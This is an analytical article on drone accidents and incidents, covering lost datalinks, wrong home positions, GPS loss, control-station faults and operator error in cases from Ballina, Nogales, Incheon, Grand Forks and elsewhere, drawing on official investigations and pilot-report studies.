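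| Time | What failed | What the control station showed or recorded | What the pilot believed and did | What the drone did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | One corner of the map had a latitude in the wrong hemisphere | Every icon in its intended place on a picture of the beach | Believed the plan was right; reported checking it with an observer | Stood at its start position, which came correctly from GPS |
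| 9:10 a.m. and the next seven minutes | Nothing more | Manual mode from a height of 36 feet | Flew by joystick and never started the automatic route | Followed the joystick |
| Link loss, at 124 feet | The datalink, for unknown reasons | Loss of signal | Kept using the joystick | Waited for its timer to expire |
| 2 or 30 seconds later | The stored home position was wrong | Home mode, then a last position 165 meters from the start | Used the joystick without effect; reported trying a "hold" command | Flew toward the Coral Sea at 154 feet |

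The mistake began when the pilot set up the map. The pilot marked two opposite corners of the flying area in Google Earth on another computer, then copied an image of the map to the control station with a USB stick. The station could not work out the image's location by itself, so the pilot had to enter the latitude and longitude of both corners. The pilot entered the north-west corner correctly but gave the south-east corner a northern latitude.

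Ballina is at about 28.8 degrees south. If the pilot typed the right digits with the wrong hemisphere, and the station spread latitude evenly down the picture, the map of the beach would have covered about 6,400 km, from 28.8 degrees south at the top to 28.8 degrees north at the bottom. Any icon the pilot dragged onto the lower half would then have been north of the equator, as four of the waypoints were. The home icon was at 17.2 degrees south, which would be about a fifth of the way down the picture.

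The station defaulted to the northern hemisphere, and the manufacturer said that no setting could change this. Every user in Australia therefore had to correct the hemisphere for each point. This probably explains the slip, since the pilot got the first corner right and the second wrong, though the ATSB does not say so outright. The company flying the drone said that the flight manual didn't mention the default.

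The pilot reported checking the latitude, longitude and height of every waypoint with an observer before the flight, but the stored data show that the coordinates were wrong. Looking at the map would not have revealed the error, because the icons were exactly where the pilot had put them on the imported image. Some coordinates visible on the screen would not have helped either, because they were part of that image and unconnected to the values the station was using.

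A "flight plan" tab showed the planned distance and time, which could have alerted the pilot, and included a tool for measuring the map. The company's pre-flight procedures didn't include checking that tab. The manufacturer pointed out that it told pilots in its manual to verify the flight plan and the home waypoint for lost communication. The company said the manual did not explain how.

The software could also have rejected the plan by itself, or at least shown a warning. It had the drone's true start position from GPS and a home position 1,200 km away, which was too far for an aircraft that could fly for at most an hour.

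The mistake went unnoticed for seven minutes because the pilot was flying manually, so the drone did not use its waypoints or home position. The lost link exposed it, but the ATSB notes that the drone would have gone to the same place if the pilot had pressed "home" with a perfect signal.

Events after the link dropped are less clear. In home mode, the joystick has no effect until the pilot gives a "manual" command on the laptop. The manufacturer said the pilot should have used "manual" or "hold". The pilot reported trying "hold", as trained, and getting no response, but the ATSB found no record of the command in the station's data. The pilot may have misremembered, or the command may have failed before the station recorded it. Either command could have reached the drone only if the link was working again by then.

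The ATSB is also inconsistent about the timer. Its report's narrative says the drone entered home mode 30 seconds after losing the signal, and the ATSB's summary a few weeks later repeats this. But the report also says that the system starts homing after 10 seconds in automatic mode and 2 seconds in manual mode, and that in this case it took 2 seconds. Nobody can diagnose a lost link in 2 seconds, but 30 might be enough to prepare a command. This was a limited-scope inquiry meant to produce a short report, which may be why these questions remain. The ATSB also couldn't find the cause of the lost signal. The company suspected a television crew's broadcast unit about 30 meters from the control station, but the crew said it was using a satellite link that shouldn't have interfered.

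Afterward, the company added checks of entered data and flight plans to its pre-launch checklist, added nearby broadcast stations to its risk assessment form, briefed its pilots and looked into fitting independent trackers to its drones. The manufacturer reviewed its training to make sure that pilots understood coordinates and their signs. It kept the northern default because it judged that changing it could cause problems with pre-flight checks. The ATSB closed its report by calling for systems that reduce the opportunity for errors and help people detect them, but nearly all the listed changes are to training and procedures, and none is to the software that accepted the coordinates.

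Other drones can also display a home point that looks correct but is wrong. In February 2020, a DJI Inspire 2 photographing a construction site in London began flying erratically and hit a concrete structure. According to SKYbrary's summary of the British investigation, the likely cause was a home point that the drone had not set correctly, although it appeared correct on the pilot's screen. Poor GPS and compass performance contributed.

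### The Fire Scout near Washington, 2010

A drone with a correct home position may still fail to return to it. On August 2, 2010, operators lost the link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout flying from Webster Field in southern Maryland. The US Navy was testing this helicopter drone, which weighs up to 3,150 pounds (1,430 kg), for use on warships. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said a program should have made it return to the airfield immediately. Instead it flew about 23 miles toward Washington and entered restricted airspace (Cavas, 2010, *Fire Scout to resume flying at Yuma*).

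The public evidence consists of statements by naval officers and the commander of US air defenses, not a published investigation. The statements agree on the main events.

| Time | What failed | What the operators could see | What the operators believed and did | What the drone did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 75 minutes after take-off | The datalink; the Navy's statements give no cause | No communication with the drone | Had reason to expect it to fly home | Began to fly away from its base |
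| The next 20 minutes | The software that should have started the return | Still nothing from the drone | Moved to a second control station | Flew north-northwest into restricted airspace |
| After the second station connected | Nothing more | A restored link | Ordered it back to Webster Field | Returned and landed undamaged |

The figure of about 20 minutes for the silence comes from FairWeatherFlyer (2010), a forum user who reposted the Associated Press story. The second station's success suggests that the link problem was in the first station or its connection, though the Navy did not say so. The drone's transponder did send air traffic controllers a code for lost communications, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The controllers may therefore have known more about the drone than its operators did for part of the flight.

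Captain Tim Dunigan, the program manager, blamed "a software anomaly" for the aircraft's failure to follow its programmed procedures. The Register adds that the drone apparently abandoned its lost-link routine because a command reached it just as the routine was about to begin. Dunigan's statement doesn't mention the command, so this detail remains second-hand. It is plausible, because an operator with a failing link may well keep sending commands in the hope that one gets through. If The Register is right, an ordinary command cancelled the routine and the operators did nothing wrong.

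Admiral James Winnefeld, who was in charge of US air defenses, said that while the drone was out of contact, the military also had to choose between letting it run out of fuel, hopefully over a field, and shooting it down. In AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), he said that the military was about to send fighters but had not been close to shooting. The Navy said that the drone never came within 40 miles of the capital. If it flew its 23 miles in the 20 minutes without contact, it would have needed about another 35 minutes to reach the capital from 40 miles away.

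The Navy disclosed the incident more than three weeks later, and only after reporters asked. It grounded the drones, restricted how crews could operate them and changed the software. It also moved the first new flights to Yuma, Arizona, where few people live nearby. FlightGlobal reported that the restrictions and new software were in place when flights resumed in October.

Later tests found other faults in how the Fire Scout system responded to its operators. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, listed datalink reliability among the deficiencies to correct after deployments in 2010 and 2011. CDR Salamander's *Fire Scout Early Fielding Report* quotes a passage from DOT&E's June 2011 report that describes an interface taking actions unrelated to what the operator intended. Deleting a target from a list during flight caused a lost link. The space bar worked as an "Enter" key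 for whichever window was selected, and on one ship an operator's headset cord pressed it and started the self-destruct countdown. These faults don't explain the flight toward Washington, but they make a hidden flaw in the lost-link software more plausible.

Investigators in Belgium found a similar combination of faults in 2016. During a test flight, a 50 kg drone lost its control link because of a badly made cable. This should have triggered the drone's default recovery process, but a previously unidentified design flaw in the autopilot software stopped the process from working. According to SKYbrary, the drone climbed to 4,000 feet, crossed Belgium and crash-landed in northern France after its engine stopped.

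### The S-100 at Incheon, 2012

A drone can also lose satellite navigation while its datalink still works. On May 10, 2012, a Schiebel S-100, a 150 kg helicopter drone made in Austria, crashed into its own control van during a test flight at Incheon, South Korea. The crash killed a Schiebel engineer and injured the two Korean remote pilots. AIN's *UAV Crash in Korea Linked To GPS Jamming* (2012) reports that the recorders on the drone and in the ground station burned, so neither could be used to explain the crash.

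The crash, the death and the injuries are established. The drone's loss of GPS is close to established. Schiebel's managing director confirmed it at a conference, according to Shephard Media's *Heli-Pacific 2012* (2012), and North Korea had been jamming GPS in the border region on and off since April 28.

Altair, a Polish trade publication, reported that the South Korean government believed North Korean jamming caused this loss. The timing fits, and Lemondronor's *GPS loss kicked off fatal drone crash* relays reports of other GPS failures the same day, including one that made a coast guard helicopter abort its take-off. But *Avionics GPS Loss Preceded Fatal Drone Crash* notes that nobody knew whether the jammer was on at the time of the crash, and Schiebel pointed out that a drone can lose GPS for many reasons, such as tall buildings.

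Schiebel's explanation of what happened next is also an attribution. In a statement quoted in *GPS loss kicked off fatal drone crash* (Marks, 2012), the company said the drone's inertial sensors allowed safe recovery without GPS. It blamed "incorrect handling and omissions" over several minutes and alleged that the pilots had not properly followed the emergency procedures. In the quoted passages, it didn't specify which steps they had allegedly missed. The company also had a commercial interest in clearing its aircraft, and the allegation is hard to check because the recorders are gone.

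Accounts differed on who was flying the drone. A police spokeswoman quoted in AFP's *Spy drone crash kills engineer in S. Korea* (2012) said all three men were controlling it from inside the vehicle. Schiebel said its engineer was only assisting the two pilots, who worked for a Korean partner.

A South Korean lawmaker, Song Young-keun, later blamed the equipment. *Austrian Spy Drone Vulnerable to GPS Jamming* (greendef, 2013) reports his claim that the S-100 couldn't withstand prolonged jamming because its backup system was less accurate and, in the worst case, could stop working. He and Schiebel may both have been partly right. Inertial sensors measure rotation and acceleration, which is enough to keep a helicopter level, but small errors accumulate in the position the computer calculates from them. A drone could therefore be recoverable for the first few minutes without GPS but become harder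 to bring back safely over time.

At Incheon, the drone stayed in the air for some minutes after GPS failed, then hit the van. No record survives of what the display showed during that time. The pilots may have seen a clear warning and mishandled it, or they may have seen a position that looked normal but was drifting. These problems would need different remedies, and Schiebel's statement doesn't help to determine which one occurred.

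Official explanations can also change. South Korea's military first blamed a mechanical failure when a Heron reconnaissance drone crashed in November 2024, but defense investigators later concluded that North Korean jamming caused the crash, according to Korea Daily's *South Korean reconnaissance drone crashed after North Korean GPS attack*. Another S-100 crashed into the sea in April 2024. Investigators blamed jamming, but the public learned this only when a lawmaker disclosed it 17 months after the crash, according to RNT Foundation's *North Korean GPS jamming caused military drone crash* (2025).

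### Lost and false positions in Singapore and Durham

On February 19, 2024, a drone flying a demonstration about a mile offshore in Singapore, out of its pilot's sight, briefly lost its satellite-navigation signal. TSIB's *UAV (DrN-35LS), near Sentosa Island Singapore, 19 February 2024* (2024), from the country's transport safety investigators, found that the pilot had five seconds to take manual control. The pilot tried but did not follow the correct procedure, and the drone fell into the sea and sank.

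TSIB describes the pilot as relatively experienced. Someone who has been watching an automatic flight must notice the problem, remember the procedure and carry it out correctly, all within five seconds. SKYbrary's *UAV, near Sentosa Island, Singapore, 2024* reports that the investigators recommended better access to the manual control function as well as better training, so they evidently did not regard this as the pilot's problem alone.

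A drone can lose track of its position without losing its signal. In March 2025, one of 540 drones in a swarm over Durham, England, climbed away from its planned path. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigation agency, reports that the drone left its geofence, the boundary set in its software, and reached 196 meters before its motors cut out automatically. It landed in a hedge 50 meters beyond the area the organizers had kept clear. The company running the show, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had led to false estimates of position and height.

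The autopilot was steering by the false position, so the effect was the same as spoofing, although no attacker was involved. The automatic cut-out stopped the drone from going farther, but also dropped it from 196 meters outside the cleared area, where there could have been people.

### Before the loss or during it

In the cases with good records, the decisive mistake usually came before the link failed. The Vapor's control station had the wrong home position before take-off. The software flaws in the Fire Scout and the Belgian drone were there even earlier, and their operators had no practical way to see them. After the link failed, the operators of all three drones had few options, and only the Fire Scout's crew had a second station that worked.

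Singapore is the clearest case of a mistake made during the loss. Incheon may be another, but that depends on the manufacturer's account. At Solent Airport in England in 2020, a mistake caused the loss. According to SKYbrary's summary, a safety pilot switched off the radio transmitter before the automatic flight control was engaged, and the drone crashed shortly after take-off.

The division is not always so clear. If the station's data are complete, the Vapor's pilot may have made a second mistake by not sending "hold" or "manual". The Singapore pilot made a mistake under pressure, but the five-second limit was part of the system long before the flight.

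Investigators may also find set-up mistakes more easily than mistakes made during the loss. A wrong coordinate stays in a file for months, while a minute of confusion at a screen may leave no trace except in the operator's memory. This would make the second kind of mistake look rarer than it is. On the other hand, investigators rarely hear about a bad plan if the link holds, as it did for the crew with the outdated route through terrain.

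The timing of a mistake affects which remedy could work. A pre-flight check of distances could have caught the error in the Vapor's home position while the drone was still on the beach. The same check would not have revealed the Fire Scout's flaw, because the stored plan was correct. To find that flaw, testers would have had to cut the link deliberately and, if The Register's account is right, send a command at the exact moment that triggered it.

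## Accident investigations of faults in the control station and the aircraft

If a control station develops a fault while the datalink still works, the drone can receive and obey a command that nobody meant to send. This happened near Nogales, Arizona, on April 25, 2006, when a Predator B crashed after its crew changed consoles. It was the first unmanned aircraft accident that the US National Transportation Safety Board had investigated (NTSB, 2007). The station's recordings show when the main events happened, to the second.

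### The Predator B near Nogales, 2006

US Customs and Border Protection owned the drone, which had a 66-foot (20-meter) wingspan and could weigh up to 10,000 pounds (4,500 kg). Its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot. He sat in a control station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona, while the drone patrolled the border at night.

The station had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Each console had a "condition lever". The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) explains that the lever's function depended on which console was flying the drone.

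| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine runs | Iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Iris locks |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Iris closes |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. If the pilot moved to that console and took control without first moving the lever, he would shut off the engine's fuel.

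A log in the station listed 16 lockups, in which the consoles' screens stopped updating, in the months since December 12, 2005. On the evening of the flight, a technician couldn't establish a link between the first console and the drone. The manufacturer's support staff told him to swap the main processor cards between the two consoles. That seemed to work, and the drone took off nearly two hours late. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, later criticized the swap because it may only have moved an unsolved fault to the backup console.

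The pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 a.m. Within the next half hour, his lower screen went blank. When the picture came back, the telemetry was frozen. He told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station.

The checklist for changing consoles had five items. The first two were to confirm that the stabilization system was on and the ignition was "hot". The pilot didn't use the checklist but said he had checked both. The third item was to match the fuel and propeller lever to its position on the old console. He told investigators that he was in a hurry and didn't match the controls.

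The checklist also called for a pilot in each seat, and the agency said its technician should have acted as copilot, but neither happened. An instructor was supposed to be in the station whenever this pilot flew, but he was in a hangar across the ramp, and the pilot called him on a cell phone.

| Time | Seconds after the transfer | What the recordings show |
|---|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | 0 | Control passes to the second console |
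| 3:32:58 | 1 | The lever is in the stop position |
| 3:33:01 | 4 | An engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
| 3:33:15 | 18 | The camera video stops |
| 3:33:48 | 51 | A speed warning appears; the nose pitches up, then down |
| 3:34:11 | 74 | The drone enters a left turn |
| 3:35:03 | 126 | All telemetry and video stop |

The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. The upper display on the first console normally included engine readings that turned red when they fell too low. Crews didn't usually show these readings on the second console, because the camera operator didn't need them, and the pilot said they weren't there after the transfer. The lower display showed the engine-out warning, but among several other highlighted warnings that weren't sorted by urgency.

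A warning tone also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the satellite link had dropped. He may have been right, because the drone shut the link down to save power after the engine stopped.

According to the technician, the pilot then said that the second console had locked up too. The NTSB found from the telemetry that it hadn't, and that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognized the failure. His belief was still reasonable, because the upper display was probably blank by then, the drone was not doing what he wanted, and he had just seen the first console freeze.

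The crew decided to start the lost-link procedure by cutting the link. The technician unplugged the first console's processor and switched off the ground antenna. Each man said this was his own idea, and no recording of their conversation exists. They expected the drone to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until someone regained contact. If both consoles really had frozen, this would have been a sensible way to keep a working drone in the air.

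With the antenna off, the wrong command stayed in force. The drone was not programmed to reopen its own fuel valve and could do so only on a command from the ground. The instructor came in shortly afterwards, looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong positions. By the time he tried to reconnect, the drone had descended too low for the radio signal to reach it.

### How the engine failure took the links with it

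The main datalink needed a clear line of sight, and the satellite backup could only change the height, speed and heading that the autopilot was holding. Once the engine stopped, the drone ran on its battery and shut down some equipment, including the satellite system, to make the charge last.

The drone also had an automatic ignition system, but according to the NTSB it worked only if the satellite system was operating. The engine failure therefore also disabled one way to restart the engine. The satellite control function on the second console was out of order before the flight.

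A mobile control station had been running all night, but it couldn't reach the drone below the line of sight either. At about 3:50 the drone hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

The transponder, which reports a drone's identity and height to air traffic control, also lost power. The controllers expected the drone to fly home at 15,000 feet, as it had after earlier lost links. A second NTSB letter titled *Safety Recommendation* (2007), addressed to the Federal Aviation Administration, explains that Customs and Border Protection routinely changed the lost-link route without telling the controllers. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency, and for nearly three hours the controllers responsible for the airspace didn't know where the drone was.

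Even with the engine running, the drone might not have done what the crew at Nogales expected. They had misread the fault and were relying on the stored lost-link plan to recover from it, but that plan was out of date. The pilot who set up the mission had entered a lost-link height of 9,000 feet, and nobody increased it when the drone moved to an area that needed a higher one. The plan would have taken the drone from 15,000 feet down through the bottom of its reserved airspace at 14,000 feet.

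### What the Board blamed and what it wanted changed

FlightGlobal reported early on that operator error had caused the crash, citing preliminary information from the Board. In its broader final statement of probable cause, the Board cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, and listed the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's poor maintenance procedures and the agency's weak oversight as factors. The statement doesn't mention the lever, but the first of the Board's 17 recommendations to Customs and Border Protection was to have the manufacturer modify the system so that nobody could shut down the engine by accident.

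The other recommendations follow the sequence of the accident closely. The Board wanted:

- distinct warnings for engine failures and console lockups, in order of urgency
- battery power for the transponder and everything else essential to control
- a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight link
- lost-link routes that end in a safe place to crash, and pilots who know those routes
- a backup pilot within reach, and recordings of conversations in the station
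- an explanation of the lockups themselves, which testers had failed to reproduce.

Five more recommendations went to the Federal Aviation Administration. One would require every drone operator to report safety-related malfunctions in writing within 30 days. Such a rule might have drawn attention to the lockups before the crash.

Engineers had proposed a change that would block a transfer while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. The Board couldn't judge it in 2007 because neither the agency nor the manufacturer had released the design details. In their 2012 survey, reported in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*, Concannon and Worrells found that 34 of 39 pilots and sensor operators agreed that their drone had measures to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. Only 24 agreed that its audible warnings were adequate, and 21 disagreed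 that the controls reflected modern human-factors engineering.

This evidence is useful but fairly weak, because the respondents chose to take part, Concannon worked for General Atomics, and a crew member can believe that a safeguard works without having tested it. Still, the respondents were more willing to credit the fix for the lever than the design of the whole console.

### What the Watchkeeper crew saw, expected and did

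In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues looked for lessons for uncrewed ships in the crash of a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance drone, at West Wales Airport on June 13, 2018. They wanted to understand why the crew's commands made sense to the crew at the time.

Their method comes from the perceptual cycle, a 1976 model by the psychologist Ulric Neisser. In this model, information from the world triggers an expectation built on past experience, called a schema. The schema guides what the person does, and the result supplies new information. With help from four specialists, the team sorted the contents of the official accident report into information, schemas and actions along a timeline. They then built a second version showing how the landing should have gone, and compared the two.

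The drone was landing itself in crosswind gusts of up to 15 knots. Its landing system did not sense contact with the ground in the time allowed, so the drone abandoned the attempt and began to climb for another. The crew missed an alert that appeared on the display they used to follow the landing.

The crew were watching the video, which showed the drone leaving the runway and then grass beneath it. An air traffic controller had already reported that it had touched down. Earlier landings at this airport had drifted off the centerline, so the first sideways movement probably didn't seem strange. They concluded that the drone was on the ground and running across the grass.

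Four seconds after the system abandoned the landing, the first pilot pressed the manual abort button, which had no effect because the drone was already aborting. Two seconds later, with the drone 40 feet up, he cut the engine. The crew knew from earlier trials that a Watchkeeper slows down much faster on grass than on a runway, and thought the engine had to stop quickly. The drone came down across a road and hit a tree.

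Lynch and colleagues classify this as a mode error because cutting the engine was appropriate for a drone on the ground but not for one that was climbing. They also show why the video was so persuasive. The crew relied mainly on a camera meant for reconnaissance to judge whether the drone had landed. The second pilot had turned the camera backward for landing, as the procedure required, to protect the lens. He then reported a drift to the left when the drone was drifting right.

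The lack of response to the abort command may have made matters worse, because a command that the drone is already carrying out looks much like one it has ignored. A drone did ignore a command at White Waltham, England, in April 2024, when a small Malloy T005 veered off during a software test. Dent's *Automation Again*, a newsletter from CHIRP, the UK's confidential reporting program for aviation and shipping, reprints the accident investigators' findings. The pilot tried to end the flight from his main controller, but the software did not act on that command in automatic mode. Unlike the Watchkeeper pilot, who needed to leave the controls alone, he had to try another control at once. The backup controller worked, and the drone came down on two parked airplanes.

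The perceptual cycle also helps explain the Nogales accident. The pilot saw a frozen screen, expected the second console to be a working spare, and took control there. He then saw that the drone was sinking and that information was missing, expected another lockup, and helped cut the link. Each step followed from the one before, but a correct engine reading could have kept him from expecting another lockup and helping to cut the link.

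The method is limited, though, because Lynch and colleagues worked from someone else's report and inferred much of what they put under expectations. They often write that a message "may have" triggered a belief. Their second version also benefits from hindsight. Three of the five authors worked for Thales UK, the company that supplied Watchkeeper, but they still criticised its display.

### The Global Hawk at Grand Forks, 2021

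On August 6, 2021, the US Air Force lost an RQ-4B Global Hawk worth about $64 million near Grand Forks, North Dakota. CHIRP's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation (Abridged)* reproduces the main findings of the Accident Investigation Board. As in the Nogales accident, a console froze and the decisive command came from another station.

One crew was flying the mission when their workstation locked up. The Board linked the lockup to the lack of a written procedure about making many detailed status requests in a short time. The drone turned back toward its base on a pre-programmed route. It should have descended along the way, but it didn't while the mission pilot's station still had a control link, which he had not severed. It reached the final approach fix, the point where the last part of the approach begins, too high, so it broke off the approach and went around.

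The mission pilot then cut his link, and a pilot and an instructor at the launch and recovery station took control. The pilot sent the drone an altitude override, although they could have sent it a new route. The override left the drone about 4,000 feet too high when it next reached the final approach fix, and neither the pilot nor the instructor knew this. The drone began its approach anyway, overshot and crashed in a farm field 6.8 miles north of the runway, injuring nobody.

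The Board's president found that the pilot's choice of command and the instructor's failure to correct it caused the crash. He listed the mission pilot's delay in cutting the link and the workstation lockup as significant contributors. The Board also assigned four human-factors labels, including "wrong choice of action during an operation". That label describes the override accurately but does not explain why a trained pilot chose it or why an instructor did not correct it.

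CHIRP's explanation is that the pilots did not understand the control logic and fell further behind it. The two approaches support this. The drone reached the fix too high both times, but it went around on the first approach and tried to land on the second. A pilot who had watched the first approach could reasonably have expected the drone to go around again, though the findings don't establish what these pilots expected.

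CHIRP also suggests that a pilot on board would have been less likely to stay 4,000 feet too high. That is plausible, because the view outside would have looked wrong to the pilot, while a crew reading the height on a screen has to compare it with the plan to notice the error. The drone's earlier failure to descend had given the crew a reason to make that comparison, but they were taking over the aircraft partway through a maneuver that had begun because of another crew's problem.

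CHIRP's remedy is very thorough training in the order in which a drone carries out its logic. Training would probably help, but these two pilots were active-duty military, one of them an instructor, and they still missed an error of 4,000 feet. A display that marks the difference between planned and actual height seems at least as promising.

### The AR5 at Lydd, 2025

On February 14, 2025, a control station in England lost power while controlling a Tekever AR5 drone that had taken off from Lydd Airport in Kent. The drone returned undamaged. The station drew mains electricity through a backup power supply, a battery unit that takes over if the mains fails. According to the AAIB (2025), someone disconnected a laptop from the station's power network, which isolated the backup supply.

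The AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution MK 2.3, G-TEKG* (2025) records that an alarm warned the crew when the power supply stopped receiving mains power. They started and connected a petrol generator, but the control unit still lost power and the link went down. Poor cable labels and wiring diagrams contributed, as did the battery's short endurance.

A crew would not expect to lose contact with a drone by unplugging a laptop, so this mistake was at least as easy to make as the one with the lever at Nogales. The drone flew a holding pattern until the crew set up emergency communications, and then they flew it back. The operating company has since improved its procedures, labels and diagrams, and installed a longer-lasting power supply.

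The outcome differed mainly because the AR5's fault affected only equipment on the ground. The drone's engine, navigation and transponder all kept working, so it could carry out its lost-link procedure and air traffic controllers could see it throughout. At Nogales, the crew's mistake stopped the engine, which the lost-link procedure needed, before that procedure began.

The AR5's crew also had no working control that could make things worse. Any mistakes they made with the wiring couldn't affect the drone. The holding pattern gave them time to find another way to communicate.

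The lost-link procedure had worked before, in January 2023, when a faulty satellite antenna cut the link to another AR5 over the English Channel for several minutes. The AAIB found that the drone entered a holding pattern and finished its flight normally once the link returned. Two successes don't prove that the procedure is reliable, and both drones needed enough fuel and clear airspace to wait.

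A fault on board can remove this protection. The AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) describes a test flight in which a faulty navigation module led to a loss of control and the drone did not respond to its geofence. The operator tried to recover it, confirmed that it had not strayed over a populated area, and deliberately brought it down. Waiting for the drone to hold its position would have been a mistake, because it needed the failed module to determine where it was.

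### Human error and the time available

Investigators attributed most of these crashes to some form of human error. One way to test that finding is to ask what a competent operator would have had to notice, and in how much time.

| Case | What the operator had to notice | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Nogales, before the transfer | The lever on the camera console was in the fuel cut-off position | No fixed limit; the autopilot was holding height, speed and heading |
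| Nogales, after the transfer | One engine-out warning among several others | About 2 minutes before the link went down |
| Watchkeeper | A small alert and signs of a climb, against video of grass | 6 seconds before the engine cut |
| Global Hawk | A height about 4,000 feet above the plan | From the override until the approach began |
| AR5 | The backup supply had stopped receiving power | Until its battery ran down |

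The label best fits what happened at Nogales before the transfer. The checklist was at the console and the drone was flying steadily, so the pilot could have spent a minute reading five lines. The instructor's quick diagnosis suggests that someone who knew the console could see the problem by looking at the levers.

But this pilot had little reason to think of that lever. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, which didn't have one, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training records showed no instruction in moving control between the consoles, and he hadn't completed the modules on handovers. In 2004, a change of operating positions had cut off the fuel to a similar US Coast Guard drone and shut down its engine, but that crew restarted it.

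Even a careful pilot might eventually have made the same mistake. The log recorded 16 lockups in four and a half months, or about 43 a year. If every lockup had led to a transfer in flight, and a pilot had forgotten the lever once in 100 transfers, the chance of at least one engine shutdown in a year would have been about 35 percent. The real chance was probably lower, because some lockups happened on the ground and crews cleared some by restarting the system. A console that blocked the transfer could have stopped the error from reaching the engine, whereas better pilots would only have made the error less frequent.

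The label is less convincing for the period after the transfer. The pilot had two minutes, which is a long time for someone who knows that the engine has failed. But he first had to work that out from a console whose main display lacked engine data, and he already had a plausible but wrong explanation in mind.

The Watchkeeper crew had six seconds, which was hardly enough to distrust the video and the controller's report, check another display, understand the alert and decide to do nothing. A competent pilot could have done so, especially after training on this exact situation, but that is a lot to expect of someone who believes the drone is running across a field. The official investigation named the engine cut as the cause and the display as a contributing factor. Given the timing alone, the display deserves more blame than that ranking suggests.

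The Global Hawk crew's error is harder to judge because CHIRP's abridged account does not give the time between the override and the second approach. The crew probably had longer than the Watchkeeper crew, since the drone had to fly back to the approach, but in CHIRP's view they misunderstood what it would do when it got there.

Some faults develop too quickly for any operator to respond. On June 1, 2026, a police drone weighing more than 7 kg was flying about 380 feet above West Bridgford, England, when its controller displayed a warning to land and check the motor arms. According to UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026), further warnings appeared nine seconds later and the drone began to spin out of control. To land within nine seconds, the pilot would have had to react instantly and descend straight down at about 13 meters per second, regardless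 of what was below.

The pilot sensibly turned the drone back toward its landing site, but the time to catch the fault was before take-off, when someone could have felt that one arm's locking collar was loose. The police checklist didn't require that check before every flight, although three drones of the same model had crashed in England in 2021 with unsecured arms. The police force has now added the check.

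## What pilots' reports and accident databases show

Researchers have to rely on pilots' reports to learn about errors that ended safely. They find out which problems recur in crashes by sorting hundreds of accident records into categories. Both methods cover far more flights than a single investigation, but in far less detail.

### Ninety incidents from 23 pilots

*The Cognitive Challenges of Flying a Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, 2016) gives preliminary results from a NASA study of remote pilots. The researchers met pilots in groups of two or three and asked them to recall a hazardous situation or error, or a time when someone had corrected one. Twenty-three pilots described 90 incidents.

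This method dates from the 1940s, when researchers asked pilots about their own errors and found that many came from poor cockpit design. The answers led to the standardized modern cockpit. Hobbs and his colleagues hoped to learn as much about control stations. At the time, few remote pilots were sending reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary program for all of aviation.

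*C2-Related Incidents Reported by UAS Pilots* (2016) explains that a note taker wrote down each account without names, and the pilots corrected the text at the end of the session. Their corrections would fix misquotations but not faulty memories. The pilots described only incidents that could appear in a public document, which probably ruled out some military ones.

The researchers sorted the problems into 12 types. Link management and quality apparently came up most often, followed by controls and displays, mode errors and other automation problems, and control transfers. Outdated lost-link plans were near the bottom of the list, just above illusions caused by the camera view. Their chart's scale ends at 20 mentions, so even the most common type came up in at most about 22 percent of the incidents.

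The order is a poor guide to danger. A pilot notices a bad link every time but may never discover an outdated lost-link plan.

The sample also leans toward large aircraft. Of the 90 incidents, 73 involved drones of more than 2,000 pounds (900 kg) and 17 involved drones of less than 400 pounds (180 kg). The study is therefore much better evidence about military-style control stations than about a quadcopter that one person flies from a tablet.

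### What went wrong with links and stored plans

Pilots had trouble with lost-link timers that were too short and others that were far too long. One pilot was flying about 90 kilometers from the antenna when a mountain peak blocked the signal for about a second, and the drone went into its emergency mode. The pilot had programmed the right plan and said the aircraft might otherwise have been lost.

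The pilot who set his time-out to just under the length of the mission was flying a small drone over the pole, where the satellite connection was very poor. Before that, the drone had turned for home whenever it went 30 minutes without a call from the ground. Thirty minutes is already a long time-out, so on a bad enough link almost any reasonable setting can make a drone turn back unnecessarily.

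The same talk on datalink incidents includes a third pilot's account of coming on duty to find a drone that had already lost its link. The previous pilot had programmed "lost link okay" for three hours while the drone circled under satellite control. The new pilot didn't want to accept an aircraft whose position and behavior were unknown, but eventually did, and a station with a direct radio link then took it over.

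The drone never flew the stored route through terrain that a new crew caught at a handover, because its link held. In *Identification of Human Factors in Unmanned Aviation via Pilot Incident Reports*, an earlier talk by Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, a pilot describes sending another drone to a practice area near high ground, where it descended behind the terrain and did lose its link. Its lost-link procedure turned it toward a point on the other side, straight at the terrain. The signal got through when the drone happened to pass a gap in the mountains, and the crew sent it a better plan.

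Ordinary equipment trouble on the ground could also affect several aircraft at once. One unit lost its links to all its drones when a power company cut a line. The control station's backup supply lasted at most 18 minutes and ran out before the generators were running. Years later, the AR5 crew at Lydd lost their link through a similar power problem.

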